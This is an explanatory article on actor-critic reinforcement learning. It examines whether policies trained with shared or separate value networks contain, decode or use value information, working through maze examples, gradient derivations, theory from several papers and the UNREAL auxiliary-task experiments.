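# Shared and separate policy and value networks, and whether the policy contains value information

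## How an agent's policy and value estimate are connected

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by letting it act in an environment and rewarding it for what it achieves. Many agents have two outputs, a policy and a value estimate. The policy turns what the agent observes into a probability for each possible action. The value estimate is a single number that predicts how much future reward the agent will collect. Researchers also call the two parts the actor and the critic, and a method that trains them together is an actor-critic method.

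The policy and the value estimate often come from one neural network, so training the value estimate also changes layers that the policy depends on. This raises the question of whether a trained policy contains a prediction of its own success, and whether that prediction affects what the agent does.

### Return, value and advantage

Suppose an agent in a maze sees the maze from above, moves one square per step, and receives a reward of 10 when it steps onto the goal and no other reward. It stands at a junction where the right-hand passage reaches the goal in three steps and the left-hand passage in five. Its policy gives each passage a probability of one half, and once the agent enters a passage, it follows it to the goal.

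The return is the sum of all rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, each step of delay multiplies a reward's contribution by 0.9. If the agent goes right, the reward of 10 comes on the third step, after two steps of delay, so the return is 10 × 0.9² = 8.1. If it goes left, the return is 10 × 0.9⁴, or about 6.56.

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook, builds three further quantities on the return:

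- The state value, V(s), is the return to expect from state s if the agent goes on following its policy. At the junction it is the average of 8.1 and 6.56, which is 7.33.
- The action value, Q(s, a), is the return to expect if the agent takes action a now and follows its policy afterwards: 8.1 for right, 6.56 for left.
- The advantage is the difference, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Going right has an advantage of +0.77 and going left of −0.77.

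A state value depends on the policy as well as on the state. Once the agent has learned always to turn right, the junction is worth 8.1 and the advantage of turning right is zero, even though the environment is the same. A state value alone, such as 7.33, also doesn't show which way to turn, because that depends on the difference between the two action values. This difference in turn depends on discounting. In Murphy's example of a one-dimensional grid, if future rewards are not discounted, every action that leaves the goal within reach has the same value, so a short route is valued no higher than a long one.

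### The actor-critic training loop

Some methods have no separate policy. In Q-learning, the agent learns action values and, apart from some random exploration, takes the action with the highest value, so its value estimates drive its behaviour. In actor-critic methods, the policy has its own output, so whether the value estimates drive behaviour is an open question. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced a widely used actor-critic method, proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO training repeats the same few steps many times.

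The agent first follows its current policy for a fixed number of steps, and the training program stores the observations, actions and rewards.

The program then estimates returns. A stored stretch may stop before the agent reaches the goal, so the program uses the critic's estimate in place of the rewards that would have followed. In the simplest version, it adds the reward just received to 0.9 times the critic's estimate for the next state. Turning right at the junction earns no reward and leads to a square the critic values at 9, so the estimated return is 0 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.1.

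The program then computes the advantage by subtracting the critic's estimate for the current state, 7.33, from 8.1, which gives the +0.77 from before. This advantage is only as accurate as the critic's estimates. If an untrained critic outputs zero everywhere, the step onto the goal has an advantage of 10, every earlier step has an advantage of zero, and the good turn at the junction gets no credit. PPO implementations therefore usually blend estimates that look one step ahead with estimates that look further. The longer ones rely less on the critic but are noisier, because they add up more chance events.

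Why subtract anything? Both passages lead to the goal, so both have a positive return, and an update based on raw returns would push up the probability of whichever direction the agent happened to try. Over enough samples the better direction would still win, but slowly. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, another textbook, gives the short proof that subtracting a state value leaves the expected update unchanged. For any number b(s) that does not depend on the action,

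$$\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,\nabla \log \pi(a\mid s)\,b(s) = b(s)\,\nabla \sum_a \pi(a\mid s) = b(s)\,\nabla 1 = 0,$$

where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a. The subtraction only removes noise. Bista calls the critic "a learned measuring instrument", which seems about right.

Once it has the advantages, the program updates the policy. For each stored step, it divides the new policy's probability of the action taken by the old policy's probability of the same action, and multiplies this ratio by the advantage. Maximising the result raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected and lowers that of the others. PPO limits this incentive, so that once the ratio has moved more than, say, 20 per cent in the favourable direction, moving it further no longer increases the result. A move in the unfavourable direction always counts in full. On seven simulated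 robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, Schulman and colleagues report an average of 0.82 with the limit at 20 per cent and −0.39 without any limit or penalty.

The critic gets an update from the same data. Its loss is the squared gap between its estimates and the estimated returns:

$$L_{\text{value}} = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\left(V(s_t) - V_t^{\text{target}}\right)^2\right]$$

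Here the target is the estimated return from step t, and the average is over the stored steps. The agent then goes back to the maze with its new policy.

During the policy update, the program treats each advantage as a fixed number. Bista warns that forgetting to do this is a common bug, which lets the policy loss change the critic too. In a correct implementation, the critic affects the policy loss only through the advantages.

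An agent uses the critic only during training, unless it searches ahead before each move, as the board-game program AlphaZero does, and consults value estimates during the search. A trained PPO agent chooses actions using only its action probabilities, and deleting its value output would leave those probabilities unchanged. But the deletion would not undo any changes that the value loss had made to layers it shares with the policy.

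### Four ways of wiring the two outputs

Those layers are the torso, which processes the observation. A head is the last layer or layers, which turn the torso's features into one output. A loss can change a layer only if its gradient, the signal for how to adjust each parameter, flows back that far. Four arrangements are in use, one of them in two versions:

| Wiring | What changes the torso that the policy reads | What the critic's value loss changes |
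|---|---|---|
| Shared torso | Policy loss and value loss | The value head and the shared torso |
| Separate networks | Policy loss only | The critic network only |
| Shared torso, stop-gradient on the value loss | Policy loss only | The value head only |
| Shared torso, stop-gradient on the policy loss | Value loss only | The value head and the shared torso |
| Separate critic, plus an extra value head on the policy network | Policy loss and the extra head's loss | The critic network only |

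In every row the policy loss is the only one of these losses that changes the policy head.

Murphy describes the shared torso as common practice, and *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adds that this holds especially for agents that learn from images. Features learned for one output can help the other, but the designer has to choose a weight for each loss and add the two together. Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues (2020), in *Phasic Policy Gradient*, point out that whatever the weights, progress on one objective may interfere with the other. They also object that a shared torso practically requires both losses to use the same data the same number of times, though the value loss tolerates more reuse.

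Separate networks avoid this but need roughly twice the parameters. Schulman and colleagues used them in the robotics experiments above, which made the weight on the value loss irrelevant. With separate networks, the value loss cannot directly adjust the policy network's parameters, but the two networks still affect each other. The critic supplies the advantages used to train the policy, and the policy determines which parts of the maze the agent sees next.

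A stop-gradient provides much the same protection inside a single network by letting activations pass forward while blocking the gradient backward. If it blocks the value loss, the value head has to use features trained only by the policy loss. If it blocks the policy loss instead, the policy head chooses actions from features that only the value loss has trained.

The remaining arrangement has two value estimates. A separate critic supplies the advantages, and an extra head on the policy network also predicts value. Cobbe and colleagues, whose phasic policy gradient method uses this design, say that the extra head exists purely to train features for the policy. The extra head can also predict something other than state value. *Reinforcement learning to choose optimizers* (2026) uses a separate critic and an extra head that predicts advantages. The paper's reason is that predicting returns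 requires details of the particular task instance, and a policy that shares those details overfits to them.

The number of networks is a poor guide to whether a value loss shaped the policy, which depends on which layers the loss's gradients reached and when. Phasic policy gradient has separate networks, but a value loss also trains the policy network's torso. If an agent has one torso but always blocks the value loss's gradient from reaching it, the value loss never trains the policy's layers. Cobbe and colleagues also built a single-network version of phasic policy gradient that blocks the value gradient while the policy trains and lets it through in periodic phases in between.

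### Trained in, decodable, used

Three different claims can hide behind the statement that a policy "contains value information".

One possible connection between an agent's policy and its value estimate is that a value loss trained the layers the policy uses. Whether this happened can be determined from the network's architecture and training code, without examining its weights or activations.

Another is that value is decodable from those layers, meaning that a probe (a small model fitted after training) can predict the state value from their activations.

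The last claim is that the policy uses the value information. If it does, changing that information in the activations changes the actions in the direction the information predicts.

If a value loss trains a torso shared by the policy and an accurate critic, value can be decoded from that torso, since the value head is itself a small model that does so. But being able to decode value from a policy's features does not show that a value loss trained them. Much of the evidence here comes from Procgen, a benchmark of 16 games built to measure how well agents generalise. A program generates each game's levels, so an agent can train on one set and be tested on new ones. In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) trained PPO agents on Procgen and estimated how much information about value the policy's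 features carried. This estimate was 37 per cent higher with separate networks than with a shared torso, even though no value loss had reached the policy's layers in the separate networks.

The maze shows one way a policy can contain value information without being trained to predict value. A policy that finds short routes may well keep track of the distance to the goal. If the goal is always worth 10 and the agent heads straight for it, the value of a square d steps away is 10 × 0.9^(d−1), so anything that encodes distance also encodes value. A probe for value would succeed, but it would be hard to conclude from this that the network represents value rather than distance.

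Even if a network contains value information, the policy head may give no weight to the features that the value head or a probe relies on, and it doesn't need them at the junction. If the environment also had an exit that pays 5 at once, the agent should take it whenever the goal is eight or more steps away, because the goal is then worth at most 10 × 0.9⁷, or about 4.8. An estimate of success would help the agent decide whether to leave. To test whether the policy uses such an estimate, an experimenter could raise it inside the network while the agent stands ten steps from the goal. If the policy uses the estimate, the agent should pass up the exit and keep walking. If the agent still leaves, the policy was not relying on what the experimenter changed, however well a probe could read it.

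The distinction matters most to someone who finds such an estimate in an agent and wants to interpret it as the agent's judgment of its own prospects. That interpretation fits the estimate's content reasonably well, since a state value predicts how well this agent will do given how it acts. But designers train a network with a shared torso to predict value so that they can compute advantages, so finding the estimate there is little evidence of how the agent chooses actions. Claiming that the agent left the maze because it expected to fail requires evidence that the policy uses the estimate. A decodable estimate is enough for someone who only wants a warning before the agent fails, provided that the probe still works on levels it was not fitted to.

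## What theory predicts about value features in shared layers

Take an agent with a shared torso, and let z be the activations of the torso's last layer. The training program adds the policy loss and the value loss, with a weight c on the second, and follows the gradient of the sum. By the chain rule, the gradient that reaches the torso's parameters θ is

$$\nabla_\theta L = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial z}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top}\left(\frac{\partial L_{\text{policy}}}{\partial z} + c\,\frac{\partial L_{\text{value}}}{\partial z}\right)\right].$$

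Each term in the inner bracket is the direction in which one loss pushes the activations. The two pushes can reinforce each other, cancel, or act on different units, and the torso receives only their sum. Using separate networks or a stop-gradient on the value loss removes the second term.

If the value head is linear, so that V = w·z + b, and the loss is half the squared error (the half only rescales the learning rate), the second term is (V − target)·w. A value error therefore moves the features along the head's weight vector. Lyle and Rowland (2021), in *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics*, derive the same rule for temporal-difference (TD) learning, in which the target contains the critic's own estimate for the next state. They also point out that where rewards are rare, the agent may first learn to predict roughly zero everywhere by shrinking w, and once w is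 near zero the features stop changing. So a value loss doesn't guarantee value features, even in a shared torso.

### Decodable by construction

If the value head is linear, the best linear probe of the last shared layer predicts returns at least as well as the value head does on any set of states, because the probe could use the value head's own weights. Lyle and Rowland show that a linear head can express a value function exactly only if that function is a weighted sum of the features, with the same weights for every state. When the value head is accurate, finding value in that layer with a probe therefore adds nothing to what the value head's accuracy already shows.

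If the value head has its own hidden layers, this argument guarantees only that some nonlinear probe will succeed. It doesn't apply to earlier layers, or to new game levels on which the value head is wrong. It also doesn't apply to hidden layers inside the policy head, which the value loss never trains and which may discard information the policy doesn't need. Finding value information there, or in a policy network never trained on a value loss, would therefore be informative.

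### A network with two hidden units

A very small network can show the difference between the presence of a value feature and its use. It has two inputs: x₁ is +1 if the goal lies to the right and −1 if it lies to the left, and x₂ is +1 if the goal is near and −1 if it is far. All four combinations are equally common. The torso computes two shared units, h = Wx, where W starts as 0.1 times the identity matrix, so initially h₁ = 0.1·x₁ and h₂ = 0.1·x₂. The value head outputs 5 + h₂, and its target is 5 + 2·x₂, which is 7 when the goal is near and 3 when it is far. Both heads stay fixed, and only W is trained.

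The value error is (5 + 0.1·x₂) − (5 + 2·x₂) = −1.9·x₂. The gradient for W₂₂, the weight from x₂ to h₂, is this error times the value head's weight on h₂, which is 1, times x₂. This equals −1.9 for every observation, so one averaged step at a learning rate of 0.1 raises W₂₂ from 0.10 to 0.29. The gradient for the weight from x₁ to h₂ is −1.9·x₁·x₂, which averages to zero. The weights into h₁ don't change, because the value head's weight on h₁ is zero.

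If an attached policy uses h₁ as its logit for going right, the score that it converts into a probability, then the step doesn't change that logit. The distance feature next to h₁ has nearly tripled in size, but the agent's behaviour hasn't changed because the policy doesn't use that feature.

Attach instead a policy with the logit h₁ + 0.5·h₂. A positive logit means that the agent prefers to go right.

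| Goal | Logit before | Logit after | Preference after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, near | 0.150 | 0.245 | Right (correct) |
| Right, far | 0.050 | −0.045 | Left (wrong) |
| Left, near | −0.050 | 0.045 | Right (wrong) |
| Left, far | −0.150 | −0.245 | Left (correct) |

The policy favoured the correct side in all four situations, but after one value step it favours the wrong side in two of them. This interference occurs because the value loss enlarged a feature to which the policy head happened to give some weight, even though it did not change the head itself. The probabilities change only slightly (from 51.2 to 48.9 per cent for going right when the goal is right and far), but further value steps would change them more.

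The policy loss would counteract this interference. Suppose the correct side earns a reward 1 higher than the wrong side. One policy step at the same learning rate raises the logit for "right, far" by about 0.03, to −0.014, which still has the wrong sign. Almost all of this increase comes from strengthening the signal about the side, since the policy loss's gradient on W₂₂ is close to zero. The policy would recover with more policy steps, or if the head could learn to reduce its weight of 0.5 on h₂. Keeping the heads fixed therefore exaggerates how long the interference has to last.

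Probe accuracy would not show any of this. Before the value step, a probe that multiplies h₂ by 20 and adds 5 predicts the target perfectly. Afterwards, a probe that multiplies h₂ by about 6.9 does the same. Distance was already decodable, and the value loss only made it larger relative to the other feature.

An intervention could also mislead. Raising h₂ in the second network would make the agent go right more often, which would show that the policy head reads the feature. But the goal being near is not a reason to go right, so this wouldn't count as using value information in the sense defined earlier.

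### What prediction losses put into features

The two-unit network started with a clean distance feature, but real torsos start with random features. In *On the Feature Evolution of Temporal Difference Learning*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove that a single TD step can improve random features. They study critics with one hidden layer in constructed environments, where the predictable part of the return is an unknown quadratic function of a d-dimensional observation. To isolate the features' contribution, they compare two updates from the same start on the same data. One changes both the hidden layer and the head, and the other changes only the head, as a stop-gradient on the value loss would. The full update responds to the quadratic signal 2(d + 1) times as strongly as the head-only update, or 22 times as strongly for a ten-dimensional observation.

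The proof assumes a wide network, plenty of data, an agent that acts at random and a first target that already contains some signal. The result makes it credible that a value loss quickly puts predictive features into a torso. But the setup has no policy head, so the result doesn't show whether a policy attached to that torso would use those features.

*A Geometric Perspective on Optimal Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (Bellemare, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) notes that a torso supporting only one value function needs to output only one feature, equal to the value, so the head has nothing left to compute. The paper treats this solution as trivial and considers many targets, such as the value functions of many different policies. The best d features then span the d leading principal components of the set of targets, which are the directions along which the targets vary most. The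 theorem assumes a finite number of states, linear heads, and a torso that can assign any features to any state. Training a real network may not reach these optimal features.

Lyle and Rowland study how features change during training. They attach a very large number of value heads with random weights, hold those weights fixed, and train only the features. When the environment has no reward, the features come to span the leading eigenvectors of the transition matrix, which lists the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state. Roughly, these eigenvectors are the patterns over states that fade most slowly as the agent moves about, such as which room of a building it is in.

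In this setting, value prediction fills the torso with structured features even though there is no success to predict. A policy might therefore benefit from such features without containing any estimate of its chance of success. However, when Lyle and Rowland also trained the heads, in a small four-room gridworld, the features no longer matched the theoretical prediction. *A Unifying Framework for Action-Conditional Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning* (2024) likewise describes the link between TD learning and these eigenvectors as holding under idealised conditions.

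There is also no theoretical guarantee that value features in shared layers help the policy. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists the lack of such a guarantee as a drawback of auxiliary tasks in general.

### How much value information a policy needs

Suppose a policy chooses actions with a softmax over action values, so that better actions get higher probabilities and a temperature τ sets how random the choice is. Since each action value is the state value plus the advantage, Q(s, a) = V(s) + A(s, a), the state value drops out:

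$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\tau}}{\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)/\tau}}=\frac{e^{V(s)/\tau}\,e^{A(s,a)/\tau}}{e^{V(s)/\tau}\sum_b e^{A(s,b)/\tau}}=\frac{e^{A(s,a)/\tau}}{\sum_b e^{A(s,b)/\tau}}.$$

At the maze junction described earlier, going right is worth 8.1 and going left is worth 6.56. With a temperature of 1, the agent goes right with probability 0.82. This probability depends only on the difference between the two values, so it stays the same if we replace them with the advantages, +0.77 and −0.77, or add 100 to both.

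The same algebra applies to a PPO policy's logits, although they are not action values. A value feature that adds the same amount to every action's logit has no effect on the probabilities. So even if the weights from the feature to the logits are large, they must differ between actions for the policy to use the feature.

Li and colleagues use this freedom in a proof about the two-action version of their environments. They prove that the critic's action values come close to the optimal ones, up to an offset that is the same for both actions. The offset can be as large as the rewards, so the critic's value estimates can be badly wrong, but it doesn't change which action has the higher value. An agent that picks the higher-valued action still does well, and its average shortfall per episode shrinks towards zero as the number of episodes grows.

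To suffice for acting, features must distinguish between actions. *Return-Based Contrastive Representation Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) studies an auxiliary task that groups state-action pairs by the returns they lead to. It proves that these groups determine the action values to within the range of possible returns divided by K, where K sets how fine the grouping is. If the returns come from a near-optimal policy and the grouping is fine enough, the groups also determine the best action. Grouping states by similar state values would not guarantee this.

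A softmax policy can still contain information about state value despite the cancellation. In the maze, the wrong passage adds two steps, so the gap between the two action values is always 19 per cent of the higher one. When the goal is three steps away, the gap is 1.54 and the agent goes right with probability 0.82. When it is fifteen steps away, the gap is 0.43 and the probability falls to 0.61. Because the policy is less decisive farther from the goal, a probe could estimate state value from the action probabilities alone. A successful probe may therefore be detecting how much the choice matters, which in this maze happens to track how well the agent will do.

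### The choice to quit

State value cancels because it shifts every action's value by the same amount. An action with a fixed payoff changes the situation. Suppose that the maze has the exit from the earlier example, which pays 5 at once and ends the episode, and let C(s) be the value of carrying on from state s. The softmax policy then carries on with probability

$$\pi(\text{carry on}\mid s)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(C(s)-5)/\tau}}.$$

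Adding 1 to both action values still doesn't change which action is better. But moving the goal closer raises C(s) while the value of exiting stays at 5, so the difference between the two action values is now an estimate of success minus a constant. A good policy in this maze therefore needs information about value.

To act optimally, the agent only needs to know whether C(s) is above 5, which here means whether the goal is at most seven steps away. It never has to distinguish a goal eight steps away from one twenty steps away, so a crude detector of long routes would be enough. If the exit's payoff changes from one episode to the next and the agent can see it, the policy has to compare C(s) with many different thresholds, which requires a graded estimate. An experimenter who wants the agent to need a graded estimate of C(s) would therefore do better to vary the payoff than to fix it.

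The quantity that matters here, C(s), is the value of one action, while a value head learns the state value, which averages over everything the agent might do, including quitting. If an agent always quits, its state value is 5 in every state, so its value head can be perfectly accurate and still contain no information about which states were worth continuing from.

Feng and Zhong (2023), in *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, built an environment in which the agent sees a logical formula and can quit at the first step for a payoff of 0.5. Otherwise, it sets the formula's variables to true or false one at a time, and receives 1 if the formula comes out true and 0 if it doesn't. The best first move is to quit if no assignment makes the formula true, and to continue otherwise, so choosing it requires knowing whether the agent can succeed. Determining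 whether such an assignment exists is the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete, and computer scientists believe that no efficient general method exists for solving it. Feng and Zhong prove that computing the optimal policy and computing the optimal value are both NP-complete in this environment.

### Policies that are simpler than their value functions

Without a quit action, an agent can choose good actions without knowing the value of its state, and Feng and Zhong prove that the policy can be much simpler than the value function. In a second family of environments, the agent sees a circuit of logic gates. At each step it picks a gate, and the environment computes that gate's output if its inputs are known. The agent earns a reward only if the final gate outputs 1. It can act well by repeatedly picking gates whose inputs are known, without predicting the circuit's final output, even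 though the value of the starting position depends on that output.

Very shallow circuits of reasonable size can compute the optimal policy in this family. Computing the optimal action value at the first step is P-complete, so it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. Most computer scientists think such problems can't be split into many short parallel computations. A neural network with a fixed number of layers and a reasonable width can therefore represent the optimal policy, but no such network can represent the optimal action value. The result for the action value assumes that networks store numbers with limited precision and that TC⁰, a class of shallow circuits, cannot solve every problem in P. The assumption about TC⁰ is unproved but widely held.

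The quit action accounts for much of the difference between the two families. If the agent with the circuit could take 0.5 and leave, its first move would depend on the circuit's output, and the policy would be as hard to compute as the value.

These worst-case results concern optimal policies in environments designed to produce them, and they don't show that values are harder to represent in ordinary tasks. Feng and Zhong offer some evidence that they are. They trained agents on four simulated robotics tasks, then fitted networks of several sizes to the agents' behaviour and to their action values. The relative error was larger for the action values on every task and at every network size. But the behaviour they fitted was the output of a neural network, so it is less surprising that another network could copy it.

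Garcin and colleagues reach a related conclusion by asking what each output's features must contain. They call a representation optimal for the policy or the critic if it meets two conditions. First, a head that takes only this representation as input can reach the lowest loss that any representation would allow. Second, no representation that meets the first condition uses fewer distinct feature vectors.

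Their example is an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line and accepts or rejects each one. It earns more for a correct decision than for a wrong one, and the episode ends early if it accepts a defective part. Each game level has its own part specifications and number of parts. Two feature vectors are enough for the policy, one for "accept" and one for "reject".

The critic needs different features. If a correct decision earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and there is no discounting, an agent that makes no mistakes has a state value of 3 whenever three parts remain, whether the current part is good or defective. The critic's optimal representation therefore has one feature vector for each possible value, and each vector covers both good and defective parts. A policy head that could read only these features couldn't tell good parts from defective ones, so it couldn't act optimally. Garcin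 and colleagues say the best it could do is always reject, which avoids ending the episode early, but always accepting earns more if defects are rare.

If the optimal representation for an output is the one with the fewest distinct feature vectors, a shared torso generally can't provide an optimal representation for both policy and value, because the smallest representation that serves both is larger than the smallest for either. It is less clear that this matters in practice, since a torso with hundreds of units has room for both kinds of features and ordinary training doesn't minimise the number of distinct feature vectors. The argument is stronger for a torso with little spare capacity, where value features may displace features that the policy needs.

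*A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) recounts an older result that parallels the policy's half of the argument. Grouping states by their optimal action gives the smallest simplified environment that preserves the optimal policy, and an agent that acts on these groups loses no reward. However, forming the groups requires already knowing the optimal policy. The result therefore describes what information can be discarded once the policy is learned, and an agent that is still learning may well benefit from features it will not need later.

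### How value information can carry level identity

A policy might ignore surplus value features at no cost. Garcin and colleagues argue that the features can do harm when they reveal which training level the agent is in. Their argument uses mutual information, written I(Z; L), which measures how much knowing the features Z reduces uncertainty about the level L. With V for the value, the chain rule of mutual information gives

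$$I(Z;L)=\big[I(Z;V)-I(Z;V\mid L)\big]+I(Z;L\mid V).$$

The term I(Z; V | L) is the information the features add about value once the level is known, so the difference in square brackets is the level-specific part of the value information. The last term is the information the features add about the level once the value is known. According to the paper's Lemma 4.2, the level information on the left rises with the bracketed difference. This follows from the identity as long as the last term doesn't fall by as much.

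The assembly line shows how this happens. Suppose that there are two levels, one with two parts and one with four, and that the agent makes no mistakes. Pick a level at random, then one of its steps at random. In the short level the value is 2 or 1, and in the long one it is 4, 3, 2 or 1. A value of 3 or 4 gives the long level away. A feature equal to the value carries 0.31 bits of information about the level, out of a possible 1 bit. A feature that encodes only "accept" or "reject" carries none, provided that both levels have the same share of defective parts. (If the shares differ, even this feature carries a little, so some level information can be unavoidable.)

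A policy that can tell the levels apart can memorise an answer for each instead of learning to recognise defects, and the memorised answers fail on new levels. Garcin and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the drop in return from training levels to new ones, and the bound grows with the amount of information about the level in the policy's features. Because this is only an upper bound, a policy whose features contain a lot of this information may still not overfit.

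Under the lemma, only the level-specific part of value information raises the risk. If the number of steps to the goal predicts the return in the same way in every maze, a feature for that distance may reveal little about which maze it is. In Procgen, Garcin and colleagues found less level information in the policy's features when the policy had its own network than when it shared one with a PPO critic.

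### Value gradients in continuous control

The assembly-line policy chooses between two actions. A robot's motors accept a continuous range of forces, and there the differences between action values become derivatives. Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven (2026), in *Hidden States as Value Gradients*, build on a classical result from optimal control. Let x be the physical state and u the control, and suppose that the state changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)u. The agent pays a cost that depends on the state plus a cost of ½uᵀRu for its effort, where R is a matrix that sets how expensive effort is. If V* is the lowest total cost still to come, the optimal control is

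$$u^* = -R^{-1}g(x)^{\top}\nabla_x V^*(x).$$

The action depends on the slope of the value function and not on its height, so adding a constant to V* again changes nothing.

In a simple example, a cart on a line chooses its velocity u and incurs a cost of ½x² + ½u² per unit of time, where x is its position, negative to the left of the origin. The value is the lowest remaining cost, ½x², and the optimal control is u = −x. The value is 2 at both x = 2 and x = −2, but the cart should move left from the first position and right from the second. The value alone therefore can't determine the action, but its slope can, because the optimal u is the negative of the slope.

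Leeftink and colleagues apply this to recurrent policies, which carry a hidden state from one moment to the next as a form of memory. They prove that such a policy's hidden state can follow the value gradient exactly, up to a fixed linear transformation, and that the policy then acts optimally. The conditions are strict:

- The control enters the dynamics linearly and its cost is quadratic, as in the formula above.
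- The agent observes the full state without noise.
- The terms in the policy's memory update match the true dynamics and costs, through a linear transformation that stays fixed along the trajectory.
- The hidden state starts at the correct value.

The last condition is hard to meet because the correct starting value for the hidden state depends on the optimal value function, which the agent doesn't have. Designers normally start the hidden state at zero. The value function must also be differentiable, and it can fail to be when a robot's foot hits the ground. For noisy or partial observations, the paper gives an exact analysis only for linear systems with quadratic costs and Gaussian noise.

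The proposition shows that a recurrent policy could work by tracking the value gradient, but not that training produces such a policy. The cart's policy could instead store its position and reverse the sign, with no reference to value. The slope of ½x² is x, so position and value gradient are the same number here, and a probe can't separate them, just as it can't separate distance from value in the maze. Leeftink and colleagues' own experiments suggest that training for reward alone mostly doesn't produce hidden states with more information about the gradient than a linear function of the physical state provides.

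## Experiments that add reward and value prediction to a shared network

In *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks* (2016), Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues tested whether extra prediction losses help an agent learn. They added three auxiliary losses to an agent with a shared torso. The agent does not use the outputs trained by these losses when it acts. They named the resulting agent UNREAL, for unsupervised reinforcement and auxiliary learning.

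### The parts of UNREAL

The base agent uses asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C), which predates PPO. Thirty-two copies of the agent play at once and update the same weights. At each step, a copy receives an 84 by 84 pixel colour image. An encoder turns the image into 256 numbers, using two convolutional layers, which detect local patterns, and one fully connected layer. These numbers, the previous action and the latest reward go into a long short-term memory (LSTM), a recurrent network with 256 cells that retains information from earlier frames. The policy and value heads are both linear and take the LSTM's outputs as input.

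In pixel control, an extra head learns how the agent can change what it sees. The task divides the central part of the image into 400 small squares and uses the change in each square's pixels as a reward, instead of the game's own reward. For each square, the head uses Q-learning to estimate how much change each action would eventually lead to. Jaderberg and colleagues chose this task because large visual changes often accompany important events.

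In reward prediction, the encoder processes each of three consecutive frames, and a small separate network uses the three outputs to predict whether the reward at the next step will be positive, negative or zero. Rewards are rare in many games. If only one step in a hundred brings a reward, a predictor can be right 99 per cent of the time without learning anything, by always predicting zero. The training program therefore draws half of its examples from moments just before a reward or penalty. This skewed sampling would distort a value estimate, but it does no harm here because nothing else depends on the reward predictor.

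Value replay gives the value head extra training on past experience. The program stores the last 2,000 steps, draws random 20-step sequences from them, and applies the usual value loss to these again.

The agent minimises the sum of all these losses:

$$L_{\text{UNREAL}} = L_{\text{A3C}} + \lambda_{\text{VR}}L_{\text{VR}} + \lambda_{\text{PC}}\sum_c L_Q^{(c)} + \lambda_{\text{RP}}L_{\text{RP}}$$

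L_A3C contains the ordinary policy and value losses, and the other terms are the losses for value replay, pixel control (summed over the squares c) and reward prediction. Value replay and reward prediction both have a weight of 1. Each training run used a randomly chosen weight for pixel control, between 0.01 and 0.1 on one benchmark and between 0.0001 and 0.01 on the other.

The losses don't all reach the same layers:

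| Loss | Encoder | LSTM | Head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy loss | Yes | Yes | Policy |
| Value loss | Yes | Yes | Value |
| Value replay | Yes | Yes | Value |
| Pixel control | Yes | Yes | Pixel control |
| Reward prediction | Yes | No | Reward prediction |

Reward prediction trains the encoder but bypasses the LSTM, which sits between the encoder and the policy head. A feature that predicts the next reward can therefore reach the policy only if the other losses train the LSTM to pass it on. Value replay also trains the LSTM, so it shapes the outputs that the policy head receives.

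Because the value head is linear, a linear probe can decode value from the LSTM's outputs wherever the value head is accurate, in both plain A3C and UNREAL. The LSTM also receives the latest reward as an input, so a probe might find information about recent rewards in its outputs even if no loss had trained the network to predict anything.

### Results on Labyrinth and Atari

Jaderberg and colleagues tested UNREAL on 13 levels of Labyrinth, a first-person 3D game in which agents collect fruit, search mazes for a goal or tag opponents. They express scores as a percentage of an expert human's and average the three best runs from a search over training settings. The mean score rose from 54 per cent with A3C to 87 per cent with UNREAL, and the median from 45 to 92 per cent. The median slightly more than doubled. The mean rose by a factor of about 1.6, although they describe it as more than doubling.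 On average, UNREAL needed about a tenth as many steps to match A3C's best score.

On 57 Atari games, UNREAL reached a mean of 880 per cent of the human score and a median of 250 per cent, ahead of A3C and the other leading agent of the time. The mean is much higher than the median because a program can outscore people many times over in a few games.

The variant most relevant to whether the policy contains value information omits pixel control and adds only reward prediction and value replay to A3C. It beat A3C on Labyrinth, and adding pixel control raised the scores further.

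On three maze levels, Jaderberg and colleagues also tried an auxiliary loss that trains the network to reconstruct its input image. The agent learned faster at first but ended with lower scores than plain A3C. Predicting how the pixels would change worked better than reconstruction, and learning to control the changes worked better still. They think reconstruction trains the network too much on irrelevant parts of the image, while the objects that bring rewards are rarely in view, but they didn't examine the features to test this.

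### Why better scores don't identify the features

These results are good evidence that the auxiliary losses help agents of this kind learn. But the scores don't justify concluding that the policy improved because it could use features that predict success.

The losses may have helped only by improving the agent's visual features. In the fruit-gathering levels, apples bring a reward and lemons a penalty, so the reward predictor and the policy both need an encoder that can tell them apart. A feature for "apple on the left" would help the policy collect the apple, even though it contains no estimate of how well the agent will do in the episode. Pixel control supports this explanation because it improved scores without using the game's reward. The reconstruction result shows only that some kinds of visual training don't help.

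Value replay may also have helped by making the critic's value estimates more accurate. More accurate values give better advantage estimates, so the policy could improve even if its head gave no weight to any value feature.

UNREAL's network also gets more updates per step of play than A3C's, because each stored frame can enter the auxiliary losses several times. The tenfold speed-up is measured in steps of play, so some of it may come from this extra training rather than from what the network learned to predict.

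A3C already trains its shared torso on a value loss, so the experiment tests the effect of adding more value training. Measuring the effect of a value loss on a policy requires a baseline agent whose policy layers are never trained on one. Phasic policy gradient comes closer to that comparison because it adds a value loss to a policy network that would otherwise have none.

### Removing the losses from later agents

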